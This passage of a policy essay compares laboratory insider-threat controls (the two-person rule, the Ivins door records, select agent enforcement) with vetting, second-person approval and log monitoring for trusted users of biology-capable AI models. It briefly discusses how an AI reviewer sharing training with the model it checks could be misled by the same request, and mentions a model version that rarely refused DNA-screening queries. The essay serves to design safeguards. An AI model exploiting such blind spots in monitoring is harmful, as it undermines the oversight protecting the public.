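Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, disagreed with the prevailing view. Culp quotes him warning regulators that they would be failing to learn from the anthrax letters if they did not require a two-person rule, video monitoring and psychological assessments for work with the most dangerous pathogens. The regulators required none of these in October 2012. The Tier 1 rules still contain no general two-person requirement, although a laboratory can choose to adopt one.

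### Whether a companion makes the work safer

Some of the firmest opponents of the two-person rule work in level 4 laboratories, where a mistake could kill them. Scientists from the main US laboratories set out their objections in *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule* (LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues, 2009). A letter from their European counterparts, *European Perspective of 2-Person Rule for Biosafety Level 4 Laboratories* (Ippolito, Nisii and colleagues, 2009), reports that the US scientists concluded video would sometimes protect both safety and security better than a second scientist in the room. A 2013 review, *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe*, describes both groups as strongly opposed to requiring a minimum number of people at all times, whatever they are doing.

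A second person in the lab is most useful in an emergency. If a scientist faints or an animal bites someone, a person in the same room can help at once, while someone watching on a monitor has to send a colleague, who may first need to put on a protective suit. The Defense Science Board accepted this and thought the two-person rule might be worthwhile, mainly for safety, in work with animals or highly dangerous material.

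But the companion is also exposed to whatever goes wrong, and might spend hours at risk just to watch someone else work. NSABB also raised the concern that scientists who feel they are keeping a colleague waiting may become stressed or hurry. Still, requiring a companion makes sense for an injection into an infected monkey, though much less for an afternoon at a microscope. The level 4 scientists know this work better than any security official, but they would also have borne most of the inconvenience.

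### Testing the rule on known cases

Ivins was alone in the laboratory on the nights that investigators found suspicious. If he prepared the spores there, a second person might well have stopped him, because the Defense Science Board expected a second person to notice this kind of work. The rule would not have depended on anyone reading his psychiatric file. It would also have restricted everyone else who used those rooms, so it could have helped even if the FBI accused the wrong man. It would have done little against someone who took a few drops and grew the spores elsewhere, and an institute with such poor staff records might not have enforced it at night.

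Qiu and Cheng were married, so pairing them under a two-person rule would have satisfied its wording but lost most of its benefit. An employer can easily forbid couples to act as each other's second person. But even an independent companion would probably have made no difference here, because the main allegations were about undeclared ties and shared knowledge.

A large difference in rank can weaken independence as much as marriage does. When Suzuki told a laboratory assistant that there was no need to test a patient for typhoid, the assistant was a second person, but Suzuki was a doctor and could make the instruction sound routine. A student who has to watch a professor or approve the professor's work is in a position similar to the assistant's.

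Thompson's case is the best argument for the two-person rule. If she had needed a colleague's help to open the laboratory's stock of bacteria, she would have had to give an excuse, and the colleague might have remembered it when people fell ill. But hospital laboratories routinely use such cultures, and few would require two people to open a stock of bacteria that rarely kill. The rule would be easier to justify for a long-term store of Tier 1 agents, which staff open less often.

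In the 2025 incident at Fort Detrick, a researcher reportedly targeted a colleague. If this unconfirmed account is right, a rule requiring the two to work together would have given the attacker more opportunities. Laboratories that use the rule should therefore let people refuse a partner without explaining why.

### A second scientist for model users

Applied to AI models, the rule would mainly address misuse by an approved scientist with a genuine post but a hidden purpose, who would have to deceive a colleague or persuade one to help. It would not catch someone whose requests all look ordinary, just as a second person in a laboratory would probably miss the theft of a trace amount of material.

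No direct evidence shows that a second approval prevents the misuse of models, and the evidence from laboratories is mostly expert opinion. However, some of the rule's conditions are easier to meet with a model than in a laboratory. A reviewer can read the full request and the model's answer instead of watching someone work, and is not at risk of infection. Most organisations with trusted users also have another scientist who could act as reviewer. A researcher who works alone would need one from outside.

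OpenAI's terms already list separation of duties, a related idea, among their examples of insider controls. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to require a second scientist to approve a trusted user's requests.

A second scientist could approve a whole project, a sensitive request within it, or the release of the model's answer.

| What the reviewer approves | What the reviewer could catch | Main weakness |
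|---|---|---|
| A project | A purpose that makes no sense, or work the laboratory is not equipped to do | The reviewer does not see the later requests |
| A sensitive request | A question that does not fit the project | The reviewer must decide without seeing the answer |
| The release of an answer | Dangerous content in the answer itself | The reviewer has to read it |

Approving a project resembles the review that many institutions already give to experiments, and it suits a reviewer who knows the field but not the details of each day's work. Reviewing requests is better for catching a second, secret project. Reviewing answers reveals the most, because a harmless question can produce a hazardous reply. But the reviewer then sees that reply too and, like the companion in a level 4 laboratory, is exposed to the danger the rule is meant to control.

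### The cost of reviewing requests

Suppose a developer has 500 trusted users who each make 200 requests a day, and it sends 1% of the requests to a reviewer who spends five minutes on each.

- **Requests:** 500 × 200 = 100,000 a day
- **Requests for review:** 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 a day
- **Reviewing time:** 1,000 × 5 minutes = 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours a day

The developer would need at least eleven full-time specialists for 500 customers, with no time for breaks or difficult cases. If a proper judgement took fifteen minutes, the total would be 250 hours. If software agents made ten times as many requests on each user's behalf, the original figure would rise to more than 800 hours, unless the reviewer approved a whole task at once.

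Users could review one another's requests instead. Split among the 500 users, the same 83 hours come to ten minutes a day each, or two requests, which seems manageable. But the scientist who made the request would have to wait, possibly overnight if the reviewer is in another country. Some honest users would split their work into harmless-looking pieces to avoid the delay, which would make the records harder to interpret.

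Approving projects takes far less time than approving individual requests. If every user had one project, and a colleague reviewed it twice a year for two hours each time, the total would be 2,000 hours a year, or about eight hours per working day. Developers should therefore start with project approval, and require approval of individual requests only for a small set of subjects, such as the high-consequence agents that *BioTIER* would keep restricted even for verified researchers. A second person should also approve any change that gives a user wider access, since such changes are rare and their effects can last for months.

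### Approval without scrutiny

A reviewer who handles many requests and never sees a malicious one will probably start approving them without much thought. The earlier calculation about background checks assumed one malicious user in 10,000. At that rate, there is about a 5% chance that a group of 500 users contains at least one. The reviewers would approve about 250,000 requests in a working year, and quite possibly all of them would be innocent.

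Guards at Y-12 had a similar experience with alarms. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and other elderly protesters crossed several alarmed fences and reached a building that held weapons-grade uranium. Bunn explained in the CISAC discussion that a new detection system had produced ten times as many false alarms as before, and the guards had grown tired of responding.

Developers could mix invented suspicious requests with the real ones and measure how many the reviewers stop. This would work only if the reviewers did not know which requests were tests. Y-12 tested its guards with mock attacks, but contacts among the testers told the guards when and where the attacks would come.

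Each of two reviewers may assume that the other is doing the checking. Amy Zegart told the CISAC audience that this had happened before the Fort Hood shooting. FBI-led task forces in San Diego and Washington both knew that Hasan had written to a leading al-Qaeda cleric, and each thought the other was following the correspondence. Sixteen more messages sat unread in an FBI database. The two people who approve a model request should therefore check different things. A colleague could confirm that the project needs the information, while a specialist at the developer decides whether it is too dangerous to release.

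### Confidential research

Many trusted users would object to having a reviewer read their questions, because the questions reveal unpublished work. A drug company may not want outsiders to know which protein it is studying, and two academics in the same department may be competing for the same grant. A reviewer inside the organisation protects its secrets but may be a friend or subordinate of the user. A reviewer employed by the AI developer is more independent but knows less about the project, and customers may not want the developer's staff to read their requests.

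For most organisations, the best second person would be a scientist from another team who has signed the same confidentiality agreement as the user and does not report to the user. The organisation could give the developer the approver's name without revealing the project's content. Where a laboratory head manages access, as in OpenAI's academic programme, the university should appoint someone outside the laboratory to review the head's own projects.

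### Software as the second person

NSABB was willing to count video as a second observer, so it is reasonable to ask whether an AI reviewer could count too. It would always be present and would cost far less than eleven specialists. It might also object where a junior colleague would stay silent, because it would have no friendship with the user and no career to protect.

An AI reviewer's understanding is harder to judge. The leading models outscore virologists on written tests, but expert users have found serious errors in the models' work. A model also has only the information someone gives it. That may leave out things a colleague down the corridor might know, such as that a project ended last month or that the user has recently gained access to a dangerous agent.

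The weakest point of an AI reviewer is its independence from the model it checks. If the two are copies of the same model, or were trained similarly, a request that misleads one may mislead the other. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that hardly ever refused SecureBio's requests about DNA screening would have been a poor check on another copy of itself. A separately trained reviewer from another company would probably share fewer of the model's faults, but the customer would have to let a second company see its research.

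An automated reviewer should therefore choose which requests a person sees, but should not provide the second approval for the most sensitive ones. If it reduced the share needing human review from 1% to 0.1%, the work would fall from 83 hours a day to about eight. The developer would still need people to check a random sample of the requests the software let through, to find out what it was missing.

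## Monitoring what authorised people do

Behavioural monitoring looks for signs of misuse in what people with access have already done, whereas a second person can stop an action before it happens. The information comes from colleagues and records.

To monitor authorised people, an institution has to record their activity, review the record and act on what it finds. Recording is easy because a door lock or a server can do it automatically. Reviewing means comparing the record with a baseline, such as the person's past habits or assigned work. The response can range from asking a question to cutting off access. Fort Detrick had a precise record of when Ivins entered and left his laboratory in 2001, but nobody seems to have examined the pattern until the criminal investigation.

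### Ivins's nights in the laboratory

Ivins kept his flask in a containment suite, a sealed group of rooms where staff changed clothes on the way in and showered on the way out. He swiped a card each time he entered or left, and the rules at the time let him work there alone, according to ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins*. The Department of Justice later added up his evening and weekend hours there.

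| Period in 2001 | Off-hours time in the suite | Multiple of the January–July monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| January to July | 8 h 48 min in total, about 1 h 15 min a month | 1 |
| August | 11 h 15 min | 9 |
| September | 31 h 28 min | 25 |
| October | 16 h 13 min | 13 |
| November | 6 h 20 min | 5 |
| December | 3 h 4 min | 2.4 |

The timing of some visits is more suspicious than the totals. From Friday 14 to Sunday 16 September, Ivins spent more than two hours alone in the suite each night. The first letters were posted between Monday evening and noon on Tuesday. Ivins then came in on eight consecutive nights, from 28 September to 5 October, and stayed between three and four hours on each of the last three. The second letters were posted in the next few days. The thirteen other people with access to the suite in those two months came almost entirely during working hours, and investigators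 found legitimate reasons for the exceptions.

The monthly totals are weaker evidence. The September nights just described add up to about eleven and a half hours, which leaves about 20 hours of that month's total at other times. The increase also began in mid-August, weeks before the 11 September attacks that the letters referred to. If Ivins was the sender, he may already have been planning something, or some of the extra hours may have had nothing to do with the letters. Investigators have not said whether they think the attacks prompted his plan or only sped it up.

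### Mice, home life and a security guard

Rockwood (2011), in *The Anthrax Files*, reports that Ivins gave the FBI two personal reasons for his hours. In a March 2005 interview, Ivins said he sometimes went to the laboratory "to escape" the stresses of his family. He also said he spent time in the containment suite to avoid a security guard who bothered him.

The Department of Justice rejected both. Door records showed that the guard was rarely on the same side of the building, which is a good answer because it relies on a factual check. The department also noted that Ivins had been through other difficult periods without working such hours, and that his e-mails in the week of the first mailing described an improving home life. The e-mails are less convincing, since people often tell a friend that things are better than they are.

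His former colleagues suggested a more ordinary reason, that he was conducting animal experiments. The records partly support this. On the first five of the eight consecutive nights, Ivins made notes on the health of mice in another scientist's study. On two of those nights he was in the suite for 20 and 23 minutes, probably about as long as the job took. On the other three he stayed for well over an hour, and his notebooks do not explain the longer visits just before each mailing.

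ProPublica's *Despite Evidence of FBI Bungling, New Probe Into Anthrax Killings Unlikely* also reports that Ivins had worked similar evening hours in other parts of the institute in the preceding months. The FBI replied, in a letter quoted in ProPublica's *The FBI Responds to Our Anthrax Stories*, that the relevant hours were those he spent alone in the suite where scientists handled the anthrax. These points can both be true, since a count of all his evening work would have shown that he often stayed late, even though his time near the anthrax increased 25-fold. Counting only the time near the anthrax is more useful for security, because working late in an office doesn't give anyone access to spores.

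Ivins's hours are still suspicious, but his failure to explain them is less so. The 2005 interview came more than three years after the letters, and few people could account for a particular Thursday night that long ago. Investigators did contrast his vagueness about those nights with his precise memory of other old events. If a supervisor had asked him in 2001, his answer would have been much easier to check.

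### What a reviewer could have noticed in time

If the institute had totalled everyone's off-hours time each month and flagged anyone who exceeded five times their earlier average, it would have flagged Ivins for his August total at the start of September, about two weeks before the first letters were mailed. But that total was only two and a half hours a week, which few managers would find alarming in a scientist who works with animals. It was a large increase mainly because he had previously averaged so little. September's total is much harder to dismiss, but it was complete only after the first letters had been mailed.

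In early September, a supervisor could reasonably have asked Ivins what he was working on and compared his answer with his notebooks, but would have had no grounds to take away his access. If Ivins was guilty, the question might have deterred him, or he might have had a plausible answer ready.

Investigators knew that a crime had taken place, and roughly when. They noted three visits of about a quarter of an hour to the institute's library because it had a photocopier and the letters were photocopies. Without the letters, nobody would have had reason to notice these visits. A reviewer in 2001 would have had to pick out the pattern from everybody else's late nights, without knowing which dates or rooms mattered.

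A commercial laboratory in the Midwest that held some of Ivins's spores kept records that showed more about what its staff did than Fort Detrick's door records, which gave only times. Its staff had to account for every minute in the laboratory and bill it to a contract. During the period investigators examined, employees worked late on only four nights, and each time two of them were in the suite together. Billing records can be false, but they give a reviewer a stated task to check.

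### How well anomaly detection works

Software can automate this kind of review through anomaly detection, in which a program learns what is usual for a person or group and flags departures from it. The program can miss misuse that looks like someone's normal work and can flag an honest person whose work has changed.

Reliable error rates for insider detection are hard to obtain because measuring them requires records of many real insiders, and pathogen laboratories have only a handful of known cases. Researchers often test detection software on invented employees instead, so software that performs well in tests may not do so in a real workplace.

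Banks have long used a similar method to look for money laundering. Feldman and colleagues, who base their proposal for biological AI on banking rules, point out that automated detection does not have to be perfect under those rules. Software produces alerts, and people decide which ones matter. Their proposal would let several weak signals accumulate before prompting a review. This is sensible, but their paper does not test the design on real users.

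The size of the group also makes a big difference. If each of the 14 people with access to Ivins's suite behaved oddly for one month a year, a supervisor could easily manage the 14 conversations needed. A developer with 20,000 trusted users who did the same would have to look into about 80 cases every working day, nearly all of them innocent.

### Which kinds of misuse a model's records could reveal

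A developer's log can contain a person's questions and the answers they received, so it can show a reviewer much more of what the person was doing than a door record would. OpenAI says it looks for signs that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is being used for biological weapons work or malicious cyber activity, accessed without authorisation, or used in ways materially inconsistent with the customer's approved purpose. It also tries to notice when a customer's group of users changes or when the customer fails to maintain the required access controls.

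Each of the main warning signs has common innocent causes.

| Change in activity | Possible innocent cause | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| New topic | A new grant or collaboration | A supervisor who knows about the work |
| Much higher volume | A deadline, or an agent running a large analysis | The task the user gave the agent |
| Unusual hours | Travel, or a job left running overnight | Little, unless other signs are present |
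| Departure from the approved purpose | The project has moved on | An updated description from the customer |
| Several people apparently using one login | Convenience, or a company's internal tool | A separate identifier for each user |
| Related work in several accounts | A team sharing a project | The employer's list of users and projects |

Working hours, the main clue in Ivins's records, are a poor guide to the misuse of models, because a scientist can use a model from anywhere and a software agent can work all night while its user sleeps. A departure from the approved purpose is a better sign, because a reviewer can compare the activity with a written description, much as investigators could compare hours with contracts at the Midwestern laboratory. However, if the approved purpose is as broad as "vaccine research", almost anything a virologist asks will seem to fit it.

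Monitoring is probably most useful against someone who has stolen an approved user's login, because the thief is likely to behave differently from that user. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that recent misuse has included theft of business customers' credentials, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring. Someone who uses their own login for a harmful project similar to their official one is much harder to spot, because the requests in the log may look to a reviewer like their normal work.

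A log also has to show which person on a shared account made each request. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes an identifier that a customer can attach to each employee's requests, which stays the same across requests but need not reveal the employee's name. OpenAI can therefore direct a warning at one user of a company's internal tool without blaming the others. OpenAI does not appear to have made these identifiers a published condition of its biology programmes. It should, because without them a reviewer may mistake ordinary questions from twenty people for a strange set of questions from one person.

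Some patterns appear only when a reviewer looks at several accounts together. A developer can do this with its own records, but normally cannot see what the same person has asked a competitor's model. Feldman and colleagues' shared list would name people whom a developer had already banned, so it would not help anyone spot a pattern before a ban. Employers are better placed because they often pay for all the services their staff use. A laboratory's insider-threat lead could review staff accounts across those services, at least for the few people who also have access to dangerous agents.

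The best evidence that reviewing model activity can uncover biological misuse is Anthropic's disclosure in September 2026 that it had disrupted five worrying cases. The disclosure does not show how many cases such reviews miss. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how often its monitoring fails to detect misuse by trusted biology users, or how often it flags innocent ones.

### Telling research from misuse

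The subject of a request is a particularly poor warning sign when the users are biologists. Anthropic conceded that its public restrictions on subjects such as virology meant Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Monitoring that flagged the same subjects would constantly flag routine work in a virology laboratory.

OpenAI tries to deal with this by considering how risky an activity is and whether it fits the customer's approved work. This is a better test, but the reviewer needs to understand the biology and know something about the project. OpenAI promises specialist review only "where available", and its process depends partly on how the customer has set up the model and what OpenAI can see.

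A reviewer who lacks this knowledge may suspect a legitimate scientist because the name of a pathogen sounds frightening, or clear a dangerous request because the user has a doctorate and a respectable employer. Asking the user to explain the work helps prevent the first mistake, but is much less help with the second. For the most dangerous subjects, a specialist should therefore judge the content itself, even when it fits the approved purpose.

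The response should depend on how strong the evidence is. An unexplained new topic justifies a question to the employer. A request that a specialist considers plainly dangerous justifies an immediate pause followed by an investigation. The human review that Feldman and colleagues want before any suspension could be too slow overnight. Software could impose a pause of a few hours in the most serious cases, as long as a person had to approve anything longer.

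### Thirty days of records

Developers usually keep their records for a limited time. Anthropic keeps records for Mythos 5.2 for 30 days by default, with exceptions for safety investigations and legal duties, according to its *Covered Models*. When customers connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI also keeps its monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, according to its *Your data*. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or it is reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm.

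A 30-day log is long enough to investigate a recent alarm but too short to show what is normal for a person. On 5 October 2001, the day the first victim died, such a log would have gone back to 5 September. It would have included the suspicious nights before both mailings, but not the quieter months before them, which showed that those nights were unusual.

Developers could delete the full text after 30 days and keep a summary for a year. The summary could include the number of requests, their broad subjects and any alarms. It would reveal much less about a person's research, though a list of subjects might still interest a competitor. Anthropic already does something similar with some data. The November 2025 version of its *How long do you store personal data?* set a limit of two years for flagged conversations and seven years for the scores its software had assigned to them. These records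 help with people who have already set off an alarm, but they don't show how everyone else normally behaves.

### Trade secrets and promises of privacy

The more a reviewer can learn from a log of AI use, the more a competitor or prying manager could learn from it. Unlike door records, these logs may contain unpublished research and private matters such as an illness in the family. Scientists who feel watched may also switch to a less suitable tool, which would give them worse answers and leave the developer with a worse record of their work.

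Many businesses had chosen zero data retention, under which a provider promises to keep none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic withdrew this option for its strongest models in June 2026, though it has since offered eligible customers a temporary exemption for Fable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The company's staff cannot read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as when software has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The log is a valuable protection because the reviewers are also trusted insiders.

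OpenAI responded in August with Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), software looks for patterns across a customer's requests, but OpenAI's staff cannot read the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) described it as a competitive move. Competing on privacy gives companies a reason to develop less intrusive monitoring, but it may also tempt them to monitor less than they should.

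Anthropic developed its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

| Arrangement | Where the content is kept | Who can review a flagged exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its strongest models | With Anthropic or a cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | In the customer's cloud storage | The customer's staff |
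| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI but locked with the customer's keys | The customer's staff; OpenAI sees only the type and severity of the alert |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on particular customers when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it must notify them in writing first. These rules cover its business customers in general, and OpenAI does not appear to have published which arrangement applies to each of its biology customers.

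### Who should receive the warning

Anthropic's newer system sends its alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. This is the best arrangement for most false alarms. A colleague at a vaccine company can quickly recognise a legitimate experiment, and its details stay inside the company. Many customers in regulated industries told Anthropic that their own staff had to review the alerts, because strict rules govern who may see some of their information.

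Alerting the customer works much less well when the customer is the problem. An alert to the Rajneeshees' medical corporation would have gone to the people planning the attack, and Suzuki's hospital might have suppressed one to avoid embarrassment. In a small academic laboratory, the person who receives the alert may be the person who caused it. OpenAI's 24-hour reporting rule is little help if the customer will not admit there is something to report.

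Private Safety Processing is better in this respect, because OpenAI also learns that an alert has occurred and can restrict access. But OpenAI cannot tell from the alert's type and severity alone whether a virologist is designing a vaccine or something dangerous. The customer can share the exchange to appeal. If the customer refuses, OpenAI must either trust a customer it has reason to doubt or cut off one that may only be protecting a trade secret.

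An alert about a trusted biology user should go to both the developer and the customer. The flagged exchange itself could stay with the customer unless it concerned one of the most dangerous subjects. In that case, an independent specialist bound by confidentiality could read it and tell the developer only whether access should continue. Customers would have to agree to this before receiving a model with fewer safeguards. Some drug companies would probably refuse, but they could still use the public model. At a university, the alert should also go to someone outside the user's laboratory.

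## Who enforces the controls and what they cost

An alert about a scientist is of little use unless someone can make the scientist's institution act on it. In US pathogen laboratories, the Federal Select Agent Program can do this by stopping an institution's work with dangerous agents, and it can also report suspected crimes to the FBI. Developers of bio-capable AI write and enforce their own rules for trusted users, and no government agency appears to inspect how they do it.

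### How the Federal Select Agent Program enforces its rules

An institution must register before possessing a select agent. Its application lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors then check these details on site, and the institution gets a certificate only once it meets all the requirements. It must normally renew its registration every three years, and it needs permission to add a room or change the aims of its research. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments to registrations, more than half of which modified descriptions of existing research.

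Each institution also has a responsible official who oversees compliance. Under the Tier 1 rules, this official or a delegate must specifically approve anyone before they enter laboratories or storage areas outside normal hours (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security*). In 2001, such a rule would have required somebody to approve Ivins's night visits, though his work with animals might have made the approval a formality.

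The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024, 119 of them approved for Tier 1 agents. It carried out 196 inspections that year, and its inspectors can arrive unannounced. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. A 43-day lapse in federal funding delayed 19 reports, after three years in which the programme had met the target every time. Inspectors also found two violations serious enough to need immediate action, and notified both institutions within eight business days.

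When an institution breaks the rules, the programme can choose from several responses.

| Response | When the programme can use it | Cases in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan, which the institution joins voluntarily | Serious or recurring faults with no imminent danger | 1 new plan |
| Suspension of some or all work | A danger to health, safety or agricultural products | 0 |
| Revocation of the registration | The most serious or repeated failures | 0 |
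| Referral to investigators who can seek fines | Serious breaches | 1 |
| Notice to the FBI | Possible crimes, security problems, and any theft or loss | 14 |

A suspended institution must stop using its agents but may keep them in secure storage, according to *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. An individual who knowingly possesses a biological agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies can go to prison for up to ten years, even if they passed every check.

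The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) explains that institutions must immediately report any theft, loss or release, and that the two departments that run the programme must tell Congress each year how many reports they received. In 2024, institutions reported nine losses and no thefts. One institution later found its missing material, and the other eight cases were due to record-keeping problems.

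The 273 reported releases included any accident that might have exposed a worker, such as a needle injury or a bite from an infected animal. Unregistered institutions reported 190 of them. These are often hospital and diagnostic laboratories that learn a patient's sample contains a select agent only after testing it. Medical checks or treatment were given to 945 people, and nobody fell ill. The duty to report therefore reveals many harmless accidents but is much less likely to reveal a theft, because the thief will hide it.

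Reform has been slow. In May 2025 a presidential order told the White House science office to revise the policy on risky biological research and to plan oversight of some research that receives no federal funding. By August 2026 the office had published neither the revised policy nor the plan, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* describes a more modest proposal to create a separate form for reporting select agents that turn up unexpectedly. Laboratories now report these discoveries on the form for thefts, losses and releases, which is poorly suited to cases such as a forgotten vial found in a freezer.

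### Institutions that judge their own staff

The government decides who passes the FBI check, while the laboratory judges whether someone is suitable for Tier 1 work. Culp objected that the federal guidance left most of the critical decisions to the laboratory's management. An inspector can confirm that a laboratory contacted a scientist's former employers, but would find it much harder to tell whether the laboratory interpreted their answers correctly.

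The responsible official may also have to question a colleague who brings in a large share of the institution's grants. People who distrust the official can use the government's confidential hotlines, which have received at most five reports a year about select agents since 2015. About 9,000 people had access to the agents in 2024. The low number of reports might mean that laboratories resolve most concerns themselves, or that staff do not know about the hotlines or are afraid to use them.

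Even so, outside enforcement limits what an institution can hide. The institution can't choose its inspectors or refuse to show them its records, and it risks losing its registration if it conceals a problem. Suzuki's hospital faced no such inspection when it kept quiet about him.

### When the developer writes the rules

A developer that runs a trusted access programme sells the service, sets the conditions and decides whether a customer has broken them. OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion", including ending a customer's access. It can also change the terms by posting a new version online, and a customer that keeps using the programme accepts the change. By contrast, proposed changes to the select agent regulations appear in the Federal Register for public comment, as ASPR's *Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel* explains.

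OpenAI's way is much faster than federal rulemaking. More than two years passed between President Obama's order on the most dangerous agents and the final Tier 1 rule, and a developer may release several new models in that time. A company that discovers a dangerous weakness should be able to restrict access the same day.

The same freedom lets a company be too lenient with a valuable customer or too harsh with a small one, and outsiders would probably not find out in either case. Developers have reason to be careful, because a biological attack by a trusted user would be a disaster for the company's reputation. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that most of the harm would fall on the public and on governments. A company that spends heavily on preventing misuse also has higher costs than a less careful competitor.

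A customer that loses access unfairly has little protection under the programme's terms, which do not provide for an independent appeal. People the FBI classes as restricted can at least appeal to the government, though all four who did so in 2024 lost.

### Laws already passed

The select agent laws do not fill this gap, because they regulate pathogens, toxins and some genetic material. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, notes that for viruses they cover whole genomes but not shorter dangerous sequences. An AI model's explanation is even further from what these laws regulate.

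By August 2026 Congress had passed no law setting safety requirements for AI models. A June 2026 presidential order invites developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release, but the review is voluntary and covers only cybersecurity.

Two states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. A similar New York law, enacted in December 2025, requires developers to publish a safety protocol and keep detailed test results. Neither law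 appears to set standards for approving trusted users.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate the risks, test the models against attempts to misuse them, and report incidents. The models behind the leading chatbots could well fall into this group. The act does not regulate biological models as a separate category, and it exempts some systems used for scientific research.

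In Britain, the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 lets the Home Secretary order a laboratory to keep a named person away from listed pathogens. That person can appeal to an independent commission. This right of appeal is a useful precedent for AI, although the act does not cover access to models.

### Proposals for outside oversight

GovAI's proposed biosafety certificate would give developers evidence from outside the customer's organisation. Under a comparable German law from 1900, scientists who want to work with dangerous pathogens need certain qualifications and a licence from the state. A similar licence for AI users could be valid with every developer, sparing honest scientists repeated checks. But a test of laboratory practice would be a poor fit for a computational biologist who never handles pathogens.

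GovAI's second proposal is a central registry of incidents and near misses. It would build on existing systems such as the select agent reports, but include more laboratories and cover work that uses AI. A near miss might be an approved scientist's dangerous request that a reviewer stopped, or a hazardous answer that a model should have withheld. If developers also reported how many trusted users they had investigated, suspended and later cleared, researchers could start to estimate how well the vetting works and how often it harms innocent people.

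Companies may not report much to a voluntary registry, because a report could lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity. The Select Agent Program gets hundreds of reports of harmless accidents partly because the law requires them. An AI registry would probably need a similar legal requirement, with some protection for companies that report promptly. It would also have to publish totals rather than full descriptions, since a detailed account of a dangerous answer could help someone else obtain one.

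Harvard's Belfer Center proposed much broader federal regulation in August 2026. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want developers of the most capable models to test for biological risks before release, monitor for misuse afterwards and report incidents. A federal body would set the standards, and companies that submitted to independent audits could receive tax credits or some protection from liability. The government could begin without new legislation by making safety a condition of its contracts and research grants, though this would have little effect on companies that wanted neither.

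A separate proposal published by the Belfer Center would have the government license private auditors to enforce biological safeguards. Auditors could hire technical experts faster than a government agency could, but they would need protection from the companies they inspect, because an auditor chosen and paid by a developer would have a reason to overlook problems. Both proposals focus on how developers build and test their models, so the inspectors would also need standards for judging how a developer approves and supervises its users.

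The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2026, would require companies that make synthetic genes to screen their customers as well as their orders. The EU's draft Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would make DNA suppliers verify that customers have a legitimate need for certain products and report suspicious transactions. It would also set up an advisory group to watch for dangerous biological AI models and alert the EU authorities.

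In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers unduly burdensome, and its framework included no safeguards for biological risks. Overriding these laws without replacing them would remove some of the few binding rules on US developers, though a single federal standard could be better than a different law in every state.

### What the select agent rules cost research

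The best-known attempt to measure the burden of outside oversight on pathogen research found a large loss of efficiency. In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. They excluded papers that the laws would not affect, such as reviews, and compared the output with research funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent. Morse gives the results.

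| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, also gave the anthrax figures to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. But research on the unregulated bacterium became more expensive too, so the laws can't explain the whole increase. Dividing each increase by the control's gives a rough correction:

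- **Anthrax:** 5.7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3.7 times
- **Ebola:** 2.3 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.5 times

Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and had helped design the original regulations, pointed out that the study did not account for the type of research. Animal experiments in high-containment laboratories cost far more than ordinary bench work, and the price of the animals had risen. Funding for select agents also grew after the anthrax letters, and some of it probably went to buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers.

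Dias and colleagues found that the number of papers rose markedly, more institutions took part, and new researchers arrived, although many soon left. International collaboration increased in Ebola research but declined in part of the anthrax research. Scientists they interviewed said that their partnerships had survived, but that sending samples abroad had become slower and almost everyone had more paperwork.

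In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select agent researchers said the rules were affecting their collaborations, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the agents should be regulated. They rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules, though their approval is not evidence that the check stops insiders.

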